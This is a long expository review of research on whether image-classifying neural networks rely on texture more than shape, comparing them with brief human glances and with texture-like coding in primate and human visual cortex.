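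If texture helps predict ImageNet's labels, we would expect a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, though it notes that this doesn't prove causation. But when Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures with the same training settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.66. Apparently, a better architecture can extract more shape information without giving up texture, while a fixed architecture has to trade some of one for the other.

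### Changing the objective or the architecture

If labels cause texture bias, networks that learn without them should have less of it. Besides the network trained to detect rotations, Hermann and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained on other objectives without labels, again retraining only the final part to name the ImageNet classes.

As with rotation detection, some of these objectives gave a higher shape bias than the ordinary network's 21.9%. SimCLR, which trains a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But Exemplar, a similar objective, lowered shape bias to 14.4%, and an ordinary network trained with labels on the same altered photographs as SimCLR reached 40.4%. SimCLR's high score therefore seems to come more from its alterations to the photographs, which include colour distortion and blur, than from its objective. The experiment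 doesn't fully remove the influence of labels, because the final part of every network learned from ImageNet labels.

Replacing convolution had even less effect. A ResNet-50 with attention layers in place of its convolutional layers had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Convolution in the strict sense is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But each attention layer covered only a 7 by 7 neighbourhood, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of small neighbourhoods, which were Khurshudov's complaint.

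The researchers also looked for where in the network shape loses its influence. Linear classifiers trained on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer correctly identified 77.9% of the shapes in style-transfer images and 65.6% of the textures. Shape could also be decoded from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. AlexNet itself mostly answers with the texture, so its final layers must give little weight to the shape information they receive. Shape became harder to decode with each of AlexNet's fully connected layers, and in ResNet-50 it became harder to decode after average pooling. These results show that much of the texture preference arises late in the network, where training on ImageNet determines which responses count towards a class. They don't show that AlexNet represents global shape, because the classifiers could have relied on pieces of contour.

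Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most, and that the objective and architecture have smaller effects. Their results support this for the changes they tried, but none of their architectures was built specifically to represent the arrangement of parts.

### The case for an architectural cause

Kayyam instead attributes texture bias to the design of feedforward CNNs and argues that more data or altered photographs will not remove it. Small receptive fields favour fine local patterns, and pooling discards the spatial relations that define global shape. On this view, training on altered photographs changes a network's answers but not how it works, so the bias returns when the images change.

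To test the preference directly, Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square contained a grating of parallel lines and every circle contained dots, so shape or texture alone was enough to solve the task. The objects varied in size and position. After training, the networks classified new pictures of the same kind, pictures with the textures swapped, pictures with only a texture and pictures with only a shape. Kayyam repeated each condition ten times, without altering the training pictures.

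The networks classified ordinary pictures almost perfectly. When the textures were swapped, their accuracy at naming the shape fell sharply because they classified by texture instead. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so on these pictures the conflict test and the suppression test both showed a reliance on texture.

Besides a CNN, Kayyam tested a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. The perceptron has no small filters and no pooling, yet it too did better with texture than with shape. Kayyam writes that its reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone". If networks without convolution have the same preference, convolution cannot be necessary for it, and the pictures, the training procedure or both must be enough to produce it.

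The pictures themselves may well explain the preference for texture, because they probably made texture the more available cue for any network. A grating and a field of dots differ throughout the object, but a circle differs from the square around it only at the corners, which make up 21% of the square. In the texture-only test, the texture also filled the whole picture, so the networks had more of it than in training. The same type of architecture learned shape better on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, which had other shapes and textures.

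Kayyam's best evidence for the role of architecture comes from a fourth network, a CNN with sparse activity. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) had found that a CNN's strongest responses carry most of the information about structure, while the many weak ones mainly carry texture. In Kayyam's test, the sparse CNN was considerably more accurate than the ordinary one on swapped textures and on shape alone. Both networks had the same training pictures and the same loss, so a change of design can affect how much a network relies on each cue. The sparse CNN did not show this improvement on textured versions of two standard sets of small pictures, of handwritten digits and of clothing, and Kayyam does not consider sparsity a solution.

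The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Kayyam accepts that networks prefer features that are easy to extract, and adds that the architecture helps determine which features those are. Hermann and colleagues accept that architecture has some effect. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better training can remove the bias permanently. An ordinary CNN that favours shape on 62% of the relevant answers doesn't settle this, because it might return to other cues when it learns something new.

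### The same training for people and networks

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested how people and networks learn new categories from the same pictures. Each picture showed an unfamiliar object whose segments were made up of coloured patches. Two cues predicted which of five categories the object belonged to. One was always the object's overall shape. The other, which varied between experiments, was the location of one coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole object.

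Twenty-five people took part in each experiment, and a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet learned the same categories. At first, each cue always matched the correct category. In the experiments with patch location, segment colour and patch size, people learned only the shape. When the researchers showed them pictures with only the other cue, they chose the right category 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The network learned something about both cues but relied more on the non-shape cue.

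The researchers then made shape less reliable, so that it predicted the category in only 80% of the training pictures, while the other cue still predicted it in all of them. ResNet-50 switched almost entirely to the more reliable cue. People continued to use shape in the same three experiments and ignored the cue that would have given them a perfect score. The exception was the colour of the whole object, which about half of the people used when both cues were equally reliable, and 18 of 25 used when colour was more reliable.

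Malhotra and colleagues scrambled the objects so that they had no consistent shape, to test whether people had missed the other cues because shape attracted their attention. People then learned the overall colour easily (99% correct) and patch size less well (52%), but still could not learn the segment colour or the patch location. Another group did no better when the researchers told them what to look for, showed each picture for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. ResNet-50 learned all four cues. The researchers suggest that keeping track of five colours or positions overloads human memory, a limit that networks do not share.

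They also repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 that had learned to favour shape by training on photographs with swapped textures. When both cues were equally reliable, this network used shape more than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. When the other cue was more reliable, it stopped relying on shape, even if the researchers trained only the last of its 50 layers. This supports Kayyam's prediction that the bias returns when the images change, though the cues here were colours, sizes and positions, not textures. It also suggests that a CNN has no fixed bias towards texture and will use whatever separates the classes in its latest training set.

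The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people had a lifetime of experience with objects and the network had only ImageNet. Malhotra and colleagues mention studies in which very young children developed a preference for shape after being intensively taught new categories, so experience may also contribute to the human preference. But the adults kept preferring shape when the new pictures made this a disadvantage, while the network trained to favour shape lost its preference.

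## Does a brief human glance work like a texture classifier?

Malhotra's participants had at least a second to look at each new object, which is long enough to move the eyes. Karpathy's comparison was about a much shorter view, a split second in which a person might also mistake the leopard-print sofa for a leopard.

A CNN classifies a picture in one feedforward pass, in which signals travel from input to output without returning to earlier stages. The brain has many feedback connections, but they need time to act. If a picture appears for an instant and a burst of visual noise then replaces it, the brain should have time for little more than one pass too. People given only this brief glimpse should then recognise and misidentify the same pictures as a CNN, and should rely on texture.

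The last step is doubtful, because a single sweep restricts the direction of signals but not what they can represent. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes a simulated four-layer visual system in which each neuron fires at most once per picture. The first layer responds to light and dark contrasts, the second to edges, and the third to eyes and mouths. Neurons in the last layer respond when these features form a face, and hardly ever respond to photographs without one. One sweep can therefore detect an arrangement of parts. Vision transformers also process a picture in one pass, and the best of them solved most of Doshi's visual anagrams.

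The amount of processing in a sweep also differs. VanRullen counts up to ten stages between the eye and the brain areas that respond to whole objects, while ResNet-50 has 50 layers. So the analogy needs direct evidence that people who get only a glance at an image make the same errors as a texture classifier.

### One sweep and a mask

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people to decide whether each contained an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time on photographs they had never seen before, with a median reaction time of 445 ms. Much of that time is spent choosing and making a response, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The recordings for pictures with and without animals diverged after about 150 ms. Dividing that time among ten processing stages leaves about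 15 ms for each, enough for most neurons to fire only once or twice.

A backward mask is a noise image shown after the picture to cut short its processing. The mask's signals follow the picture's through the same stages and never catch up with the first of them, but they can reach the early stages before any feedback does. Suppose that each of ten stages takes 15 ms. The picture's signals leave the second stage after 30 ms and the tenth after 150 ms, so feedback sent directly from the tenth stage reaches the second after 165 ms at the earliest. If the mask replaces the picture after 30 ms, its signals leave the second stage after 60 ms, before that feedback arrives. If the mask appears after 200 ms, its signals leave the second stage after 230 ms, which gives the feedback 65 ms to act on the picture. Neighbouring stages can exchange signals sooner, so even a very short exposure restricts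 feedback but does not eliminate it entirely.

VanRullen also describes a letter experiment that shows what the first wave can do. People had to respond as fast as possible to the letter P and hold back for B or R. In some trials, a P appeared for 26 ms, then a B or R replaced it for another 26 ms. People consciously saw only the second letter. Yet for about 25 ms after they first began to tell the letters apart, they responded as they did when P appeared alone. Only responses slower than about 415 ms fully matched what they had seen.

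VanRullen concludes that one feedforward sweep can trigger a correct response, but that awareness needs feedback lasting on the order of 100 ms. This makes it harder to test the analogy with masks, because someone who names a picture after it has gone is usually reporting a conscious impression, which may already depend on more than one sweep.

### What people report after a glance

In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) let people describe pictures in their own words, whereas most experiments on rapid recognition offer a choice of answers. Twenty-two students saw 90 grayscale photographs of everyday scenes, each shown for 27 to 500 ms and followed by a mask, and typed what they had seen. Five other people scored the 1,980 descriptions for 105 attributes, such as "building" or "indoor".

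| Exposure | What the descriptions contained |
|---|---|
| 27–40 ms | Mostly words for brightness and shape, such as "dark" or "rectangular" |
| 53 ms | "Outdoor" about as much as brightness and shape |
| 67 ms | Objects more than brightness and shape |
| 67–80 ms | Indoor scenes and most particular kinds of scene |
| 107 ms | People, plants, mountains, streets and offices about as accurately as at 500 ms |

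The reports from the shortest exposures aren't evidence of a texture stage, since "rectangular" describes a shape. We also can't use the reports at different exposures to infer the order in which the brain works things out, because people stop mentioning a dark rectangle once they can call it a desk.

The results are more useful for the dispute between Karpathy and the Hacker News reader who thought people were very good at spotting things with faces and legs. At the shortest exposures, participants were better at reporting something alive than at reporting an animal. Even at 107 ms, they recognised dogs, cats and birds much less well than at 500 ms. The longer exposure didn't improve recognition of chairs and tables, though it did for furniture as a whole. People may therefore notice very quickly that a picture contains a living thing, but a tenth of a second is often too short to tell which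 animal it is.

A glance also provides some of what Karpathy called scene understanding. Participants reported games and social interactions about as accurately after 107 ms as after 500 ms, and a social interaction is a relation between people. These reports don't prove that people took in every relation, since a tennis court alone might suggest a game. The longer exposure helped greatly with details in cluttered pictures, but a glance can still reveal much more than a scene's gist (its general category or layout).

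Recognising a scene is partly separate from recognising the objects in it. In glimpses of 40 to 107 ms, how well people described a picture's setting correlated with how well they described its inanimate objects, at 0.55 on average. For people and animals together, the correlation was −0.15. Evidence about scene categories may therefore not carry over to objects, especially animals such as leopards.

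### Scenes that texture can identify

The best evidence for the analogy comes from scenes. In *When is scene identification just texture recognition?*, Renninger and Malik (2004) showed people scenes for less than 70 ms. The participants identified the scenes better than chance at every exposure and improved with more time. A model that learned texture features from scene categories and used them to identify new pictures made similar identifications and confusions. Renninger and Malik concluded that simple texture recognition can explain early scene identification. In an earlier abstract with exposures of 37 to 69 ms, *When is scene recognition just texture recognition?*, they had written more cautiously that a texture model "mostly explains" it.

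Shared confusions are better evidence than equal accuracy that a brief human glance works like a texture classifier, because two systems can be right equally often for different reasons. But shared confusions don't prove that people rely on texture. A beach and a flat field under a wide sky resemble each other in texture, colour and layout, so a model based on any one of these would tend to confuse them.

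Walker and colleagues showed people a grayscale scene for 30 ms, then asked them to choose between two categories, and compared their answers with those of a simple texture classifier. The classifier made similar errors, but people were more accurate overall. The researchers inferred that people use more than global texture even in 30 ms, though a better texture model might have closed the gap. With 150 ms, people made almost no errors.

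At 30 ms, people made more errors on man-made scenes than on natural ones, and they especially confused one indoor scene with another. We would expect this if they relied heavily on texture, because forests and beaches have distinctive surfaces, while bedrooms and living rooms share most of theirs and differ mainly in their furniture. Walker and colleagues suggest that people need to recognise such distinguishing objects to identify a particular kind of scene, and that this takes longer.

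*Building the Gist of a Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2006) describes a patient who could not recognise objects by their shape but could still identify scenes from colour and texture. It also reports an experiment with 30 ms exposures, in which false colours made it harder to recognise scenes with a typical colour, such as forests and coasts, but had no such effect on some urban scenes, whose colours vary.

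These findings make it plausible that people identify many natural scenes by texture when they have only a brief glance. The analogy is harder to apply to the leopard-print sofa, because telling a leopard from a sofa requires recognizing objects rather than scenes.

### Where the structure lies

If people identified scenes by texture alone, the positions of things in the picture would not matter. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, tested a simple version of this idea. It relies on the fact that any grayscale picture is a sum of waves:

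I(x) = Σ A(k) · cos(2π k · x + φ(k)), summed over all waves k

I(x) is the brightness at point x, and k stands for a wave's spacing and orientation. The amplitude A(k) is the wave's strength, and the phase φ(k) determines where its crests fall. Randomizing the phases preserves the amount of coarse and fine detail in each direction but scatters that detail over the picture.

The researchers showed 160 students pictures for 24 ms each. The pictures came from eight categories, including coasts, forests, highways and streets. Shortly after each picture, a label appeared and the students answered whether it fitted. Some groups judged the eight categories, and others judged only whether the scene was natural or man-made. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

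| Task | Ordinary pictures | Fully random phases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Natural or man-made | 0.97 | 0.53 |

When images kept their amplitudes but had random phases, people could hardly tell natural scenes from man-made ones. They tended to call everything natural, and 15 of 16 participants gave that answer for a picture made from a tall building. The amplitudes do contain useful information, because an earlier computer model used them alone to sort eight such categories with 86% accuracy. Adding location raised this only to 92%. People evidently can't identify scenes the way that model did.

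However, randomising the phases destroys more than layout. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so random phases would turn a leopard's rosettes into cloudy blotches. Many descriptions of texture, including the Gram matrices of Gatys and colleagues, preserve rosettes. The experiment therefore rules out only the crudest version of the texture account.

Masking experiments provide a hint that richer texture statistics matter. Loschky and colleagues (2010) compared masks made from scene textures with phase-randomised versions of the same masks. The texture masks interfered more with recognising a scene's gist. Recognisability explained just 1% of the variance in the masks' effect, so the texture masks didn't interfere more because people recognised something in them. A mask plausibly interferes most when it contains the kind of structure the brain is trying to use, but this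 experiment doesn't show that the brain uses nothing else.

Oliva and Torralba argue that people identify a scene from its coarse layout, without first recognising any objects. In one example, viewers of a blurred photograph confidently describe a street with cars and buildings, but the sharp version shows that the "buildings" are furniture. The blurred picture has too little local detail to identify anything reliably, so the impression of a street must come from the arrangement of the blobs. Their model represents this layout with features that cover the whole picture, such as one that responds to vertical structure at the top combined with horizontal structure at the bottom, as in a street.

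A description can also be texture-like within small areas and still preserve the picture's layout. The scene classifier in Grossberg and Huang's *ARTSCENE* (2007) divides a picture into a 4 by 4 grid. For each cell it records the average strength of edges in four orientations at four scales, plus the average of each of three colours, which gives 16 × (4 × 4 + 3) = 304 numbers. These numbers don't record where an edge lies within its cell, but they still distinguish sky at the top from water at the bottom.

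Human performance also depends on both texture and layout. Grossberg and Huang cite an experiment in which Vogel and colleagues either blurred scenes, which removes fine texture, or scrambled them, which removes the layout. People recognised rivers, lakes and mountains better when the scenes were blurred than when they were scrambled, and the reverse was true for coasts, forests and plains. Intact pictures were always the easiest to recognise.

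### Texture away from the centre of gaze

The texture analogy may fit peripheral vision better than central vision. In one theory, the brain keeps only a statistical summary of each region away from the centre of gaze, and these regions grow with distance from the centre. This could explain why a letter seen from the corner of the eye is legible by itself but not among other letters.

Researchers often express such summaries with a texture model by Portilla and Simoncelli, which *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* explains. The model measures four groups of statistics:

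- the distribution of brightness and the spectrum of the image
- structure that repeats at regular intervals
- how often image structures occur together across positions, orientations and scales
- how the phases of waves at different scales are related, which helps convey three-dimensional appearance

A program can then turn random noise into a picture with the same statistics, as Gatys and colleagues later did with statistics from a CNN. The result has similar edges and repeated patterns but loses the original's global arrangement.

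Such synthetic pictures can be used to test the theory. If peripheral vision retains only these statistics, people should recognise in the periphery roughly what they can recognise by looking straight at the synthetic version. Keshvari and Wijntjes applied this approach to materials such as wood and leather in *Peripheral material perception* (2024).

If the theory is right, a large part of what we see in any glance consists of texture-like summaries, because the eyes don't move to look more closely at the periphery. The resemblance to a texture classifier would still be limited, because BagNet averages its evidence over the whole picture, while in the theory each region has its own summary. Someone who glimpsed the sofa from the corner of the eye could still know that the spots were beside the lamp and below the window.

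### Rapid decisions about objects

*How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (Eberhardt, Cader and Serre, 2016) compared people and networks on an object recognition task: deciding whether a picture contains an animal. In the main experiment, 204 people saw 1,800 grayscale photographs between them, each for 50 ms, and had to answer within half a second. The researchers used this deadline instead of a mask because a mask might affect some kinds of picture more than others.

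They wanted to know which layer of a network best predicts which pictures people find hard. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate animals from everything else. The layer's confidence about a picture depends on how far the picture lies on the correct side of the classifier's boundary:

confidence = y · (w · x + b) / |w|

Here x holds the layer's responses, w and b are the classifier's weights and constant, and y is +1 for pictures with animals and −1 for the others. A negative value means the classifier was wrong. The human score for a picture was the proportion of people who answered correctly. Eberhardt and colleagues then ranked the pictures by each score and correlated the two rankings.

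The networks' accuracy rose steadily with depth. The top layer of VGG-16 reached 95.0%, or 97.0% after further training on this task, while people reached 77.4%. But agreement with people peaked at the twelfth of VGG-16's 16 layers (a correlation of 0.38) and declined in deeper layers. The correlation between two random samples of participants was 0.74. The researchers concluded that people who must decide quickly may rely on features of intermediate complexity, simpler than those in the last layers of a network.

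Intermediate layers can respond to more than texture. A unit in VGG-16's twelfth layer has a receptive field 164 pixels square, nearly three quarters of the width of the usual input, so it could respond to a head or to much of an animal's body. Even at this layer, the network agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with each other.

VGG-16 typically did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, and on objects in unusual surroundings. People did better on typical views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera. One possible reason is that people who get only a glance look for a familiar arrangement of face and body, while the network can also use a patch of scales or fur. The experiment did not separate these cues, so this explanation is a guess.

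The deadline explains part of the gap in accuracy. In a control experiment, people's accuracy rose from 74% to 84% when they had a full second to answer, and a longer limit did not raise it further. The extra time did not shift the best match towards deeper layers.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples, pictures with small changes designed to mislead networks, also mislead people. Such changes can make a network label a school bus an ostrich, and they often fool other networks, including ones whose inner workings the designer doesn't know. To make the changes more likely to affect people, Elsayed and colleagues drew on this transfer between networks and matched the early processing of the human eye and brain. Examples that worked across many networks also influenced the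 answers of people with limited viewing time.

This is good evidence that networks and hurried people share some visual features, since the pictures were designed to fool networks. It is weaker evidence that those features are textures, because a small change to the pixels can strengthen or break part of a contour as well as alter a surface. The pictures may also influence people's answers far less than they affect a network that mistakes a bus for an ostrich.

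### The sofa after 200 milliseconds

Cue-conflict images test the analogy more directly, because they resemble the sofa. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for 200 ms, followed by noise to minimise feedback in the brain and make the comparison with CNNs "as fair as possible". People still overwhelmingly classified the images by shape. In Burgert's suppression test, which also used 200 ms exposures and a mask, people lost hardly any accuracy when the texture was reduced.

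These results contradict Karpathy's comparison if "single glance" has its usual meaning in vision research, a view of up to about 200 ms without eye movements. They are less conclusive about a single sweep. In the ten-stage example, a mask after 200 ms leaves feedback 65 ms to act, and after 107 ms Fei-Fei's participants could already describe people and streets well. The mask may also have been fairly weak. It was noise with roughly the amplitudes of a natural scene but none of its structure, so it was more like Loschky's phase-randomised masks than the more disruptive texture masks.

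The position of the images also favoured shape. Geirhos and colleagues showed them at the centre of gaze, and each was 3 degrees wide, or about 5.6 cm at the viewing distance of 107 cm. A real sofa seen from across a room extends much further into the periphery, where vision may be more texture-like.

Oliva and Torralba describe hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one scene, such as a street, with the fine structure of another, such as a beach. When people saw a hybrid image for 30 ms, followed by a mask, their answers matched the coarse scene, but after 150 ms they matched the fine one. In both cases, people did not notice that the picture contained two scenes.

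For the sofa, this suggests the opposite of what Karpathy expected. The coarse part of these images contained at most 8 light-dark cycles across the picture, and the fine part at least 24. The sofa's long seat and back would remain visible in the coarse part. A print with 24 or more rosettes across the picture would fall mostly in the fine part, so a person who saw the picture for only 30 ms might notice the sofa before the leopard print. But later experiments showed that people register both scales within 30 ms and use the one that suits their task, so someone looking for animals might still rely on the spots.

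A brief human glance resembles a texture classifier mainly when people are recognising scenes. In about the first 70 ms, texture can account for many of people's successes and errors in naming a scene's category, especially outdoors, though they also use the rough positions of things. For objects at the centre of gaze, people can use shape in less time than a normal glance takes, so a CNN that follows texture is not behaving like a person who has had a single look. The 200 ms displays cannot show whether people would follow texture after a single sweep. A closer test would show the same cue-conflict images for 30 to 50 ms, follow them with a texture mask, and place some of them away from the centre of gaze.

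## Texture-like coding in the visual cortex

Several studies have found that an object and a jumble of its features produce similar responses in the brain areas that support object recognition, much as they do in a CNN. Yet people classify most cue-conflict images by shape after 200 ms. The brain and the network may therefore share many features and differ mostly in how they use them.

### The ventral stream and network models of it

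Object recognition depends on a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It starts at the back of the head with the primary visual cortex (V1) and runs forward through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (Jagadeesh, 2022) gives examples of what neurons along the way respond to. V1 neurons respond more to lines of some orientations than of others, and V2 neurons respond more to naturalistic textures than to noise. Much further along, neurons in the fusiform gyrus respond more to faces than to other objects, and researchers call regions with this kind of preference category-selective.

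To compare a network with the brain, researchers show both the same pictures and try to predict the brain's responses from the network's:

y(n, i) ≈ Σ w(n, k) · f(k, i), summed over the network's features k

Here y(n, i) is the response of recording site n to picture i, and f(k, i) is the response of network feature k to the same picture. The researchers fit the weights w on some pictures and test the predictions on others.

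CNNs do well on this test, but so do many different networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* reports that all the architectures it compared performed equally well in each brain region. It suggests that their shared structure, a deep hierarchy of filters that each cover a limited area, matters more than their differences.

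A model can predict brain activity well even if it relies on a different cue than the brain does. Suppose a neuron responded only to the outline of a leopard. In ordinary photographs that outline nearly always comes with rosettes, so a model that detected only rosettes would predict the neuron's activity quite well. To find out which cue the neuron uses, researchers need pictures that separate outline from texture, as in the behavioural tests.

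### Finding an object among its scrambles

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) made such pictures for *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*. They synthesised images that matched the features of object photographs, as measured by a trained CNN. The method resembles Gram matrix matching, but it let them control the complexity of the features separately from their arrangement. A scrambled leopard made with complex features might contain convincing pieces of coat, ear and paw in the wrong places.

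Participants saw a photograph together with two scrambled images that had the same features, and picked the odd one out. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, but people found the real object easily.

The researchers then tested whether brain responses could support the same choice. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen, and built model observers from the responses of category-selective regions. An observer of this kind can compare the three response patterns and pick the picture that differs most from the other two:

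D(i) = [d(i, j) + d(i, k)] / 2, where d is the distance between two response patterns

Suppose, for example, that the photograph's pattern is 0.8 away from each scramble's, and the scrambles' are 0.3 apart. D is then 0.8 for the photograph and 0.55 for each scramble, so the observer correctly picks the photograph. If all three distances are 0.3, the observer can only guess.

The observers built from category-selective regions could not identify the real object, and neither could a model of macaque IT or CNNs trained on ImageNet. Noise in the brain recordings doesn't explain these failures, because all of these observers could predict human performance in image categorization tasks.

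The CNNs' failure is the least surprising of these results, since the scrambles were built to match CNN features. They weren't built to match responses in the human cortex, so the failure there is more informative. But it doesn't prove that the cortex ignores arrangement. The two scrambles differ in arrangement from each other as well as from the photograph, so an observer that registered every difference could still find all three images equally different from one another. It could pick out the photograph only if its responses separated the photograph from the scrambles more than they separated the scrambles from each other.

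Jagadeesh and Gardner found that they could produce responses more selective for the natural arrangement by weighting the signals from category-selective cortex differently for each image. The cortex therefore contained the necessary information, although a simple comparison of response patterns did not reveal it. They concluded that these regions supply a set of texture-like features that the brain can recombine to recognise any object, including new kinds.

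### Recordings from monkeys

Each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons, so it could miss a minority that respond only to intact objects. Electrodes in monkeys' brains record from single neurons or small groups.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of rhesus macaques as they viewed unfamiliar objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. IT responses depended on both shape and texture, but the researchers could decode texture more accurately. They also used the responses to choose which of two images better matched a sample, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. The responses consistently favoured the texture match, about as strongly as those of deep networks did.

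The choices in this task came from the recorded responses, so they don't show what the monkeys perceived. Pose may also have contributed to the result, because turning an object changes its outline but leaves most of its surface pattern intact. Khurshudov saw this advantage in a leopard's spots. The researchers infer that IT provides texture-like features and that perceiving shape requires further processing, perhaps in areas that receive signals from IT.

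Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, used the activity of neurons to steer two image generators. DeePSim produces textural patterns without coherent objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures centred on an object. A monkey saw each picture for 100 ms, and a search algorithm used the neurons' firing rates to choose the generator settings for the next batch. A run counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level. The table covers 154 sessions with two monkeys, and each session ran both generators side by side.

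| Area | Successful runs, texture generator | Successful runs, object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The texture generator no longer had an advantage in posterior IT, the rear part of inferotemporal cortex. The final pictures from the two generators also evoked about equally strong responses there. But in CNNs, the texture generator produced stronger responses at every layer tested, including the final classification layer. By this measure, posterior IT is less biased towards texture than a CNN.

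Wang and Ponce think that the sites in posterior IT respond to small features that can occur in images from either the texture generator or the object generator. One site's responses led the texture generator to a brown curved surface and the object generator to a bird on grass, with a similar curve in its neck. A site that responds to such a curve doesn't need a whole bird or a uniform texture, so "local shape" describes its preference better than "texture".

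The evidence for shared features is statistically clear but weak. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of each picture best accounted for a site's activity. The two generators' maps had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and about zero for different sites. DeePSim's success in V1 and V4 may also be partly due to its flexibility, not only its texture. It has 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with BigGAN's 256, and can reproduce arbitrary photographs more faithfully.

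### Texforms and the perception of living things

The human ventral stream also has a large-scale layout, in which some parts respond more to animals and others to inanimate objects, with further differences between large and small objects. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested whether this layout depends on recognising the objects. They used texture synthesis to make texforms, pictures that keep some of an object's texture and coarse form but are too distorted for people to identify. In fMRI scans, texforms produced the same large-scale layout as ordinary pictures.

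This shows that much of the layout can arise without recognizing a particular object. It is weaker evidence for texture specifically, because texforms also keep coarse form. Measures of curvature predicted the brain's responses well, and a rounded outline can distinguish many animals from boxy objects even without texture cues such as fur.

People may also be able to roughly categorise pictures they cannot name. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, participants judged the categories of images synthesised to match the statistics of a network's layers. They did better than chance on some categories even with the simplest textures, and did best on broad categories, natural objects and colour pictures. A response to an unidentifiable picture may therefore reflect a vague impression of an animal.

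Other experiments indicate that texture and outline don't fully explain why the visual cortex responds differently to animals and objects. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, compared fMRI responses to animals and objects with closely matched shapes, such as a snake and a rope. In some regions, responses to the two categories still differed after the researchers accounted for outline and texture.

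In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used a different control, visual anagrams that can look like a living thing in one orientation and an object in another. They report that these pictures isolate visual processing of animacy from the simpler features that usually accompany it. Turning a picture leaves its patches of surface intact, so a count of those patches cannot explain the change in what people see.

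### Predicting brain activity from textures

If the ventral stream and CNNs share texture-like features, those features might explain why CNNs predict brain activity so well. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues tested this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024) using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. They showed 57 people 200 pictures in three versions: the original, a synthetic texture made from it, and the object without its background. Each picture appeared 20 times, for 100 ms each time.

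The researchers did not predict the voltage at each electrode directly. Instead, they measured how different the responses to each pair of pictures were, using 22 electrodes at the back of the head:

d(i, j) = 1 − x(i) · x(j) / (|x(i)| |x(j)|)

Here x(i) is the pattern of responses to picture i. The distance is 0 when two patterns have the same proportions and grows as their proportions diverge. The researchers computed the same distances for the layers of four CNNs and a vision transformer, then tested how well the network distances predicted the EEG distances for new people and pictures.

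Network features from the original photographs predicted people's EEG responses to those photographs only marginally better than features from the synthetic textures did. The predictions were most accurate when people looked at the textures. Both results held for all five networks. Loke and colleagues concluded that networks predict EEG signals largely because brains and networks are both sensitive to texture.

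But the researchers used textures much simpler than a leopard's coat, confining them to the receptive field of VGG-19's first layer, which is only three pixels wide. Statistics on that scale describe colour and very fine contrast but cannot capture a rosette. The experiment therefore suggests that simple surface properties account for much of the match between networks and EEG. EEG also blends signals from large areas of the brain, so the match may not reflect the areas that recognise objects.

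*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment…* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion. Making a network better at recognising objects does not reliably make it better at predicting brain responses, although many researchers take accurate predictions as evidence that brains and networks recognise objects by the same computations. We would expect such unreliable gains if the predictions rested on shared texture features, but also if the usual tests were too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

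Some evidence suggests that the usual tests are too easy. A Kempner Institute article, *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well but differed when researchers used them to design images that would precisely control the firing of monkeys' neurons. In category-selective regions, networks fall short even on ordinary predictions. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* compared 35 networks with eight people on 515 pictures. One person's brain responses correlated with another's at a median of 0.71, while the networks' category-selective units reached 0.56.

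### Whether the networks' textures are human textures

People and networks may both be sensitive to texture but group textures differently. Most comparisons between CNNs and the brain involve object recognition. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* that it is unclear how far the agreement between the two extends to other visual tasks.

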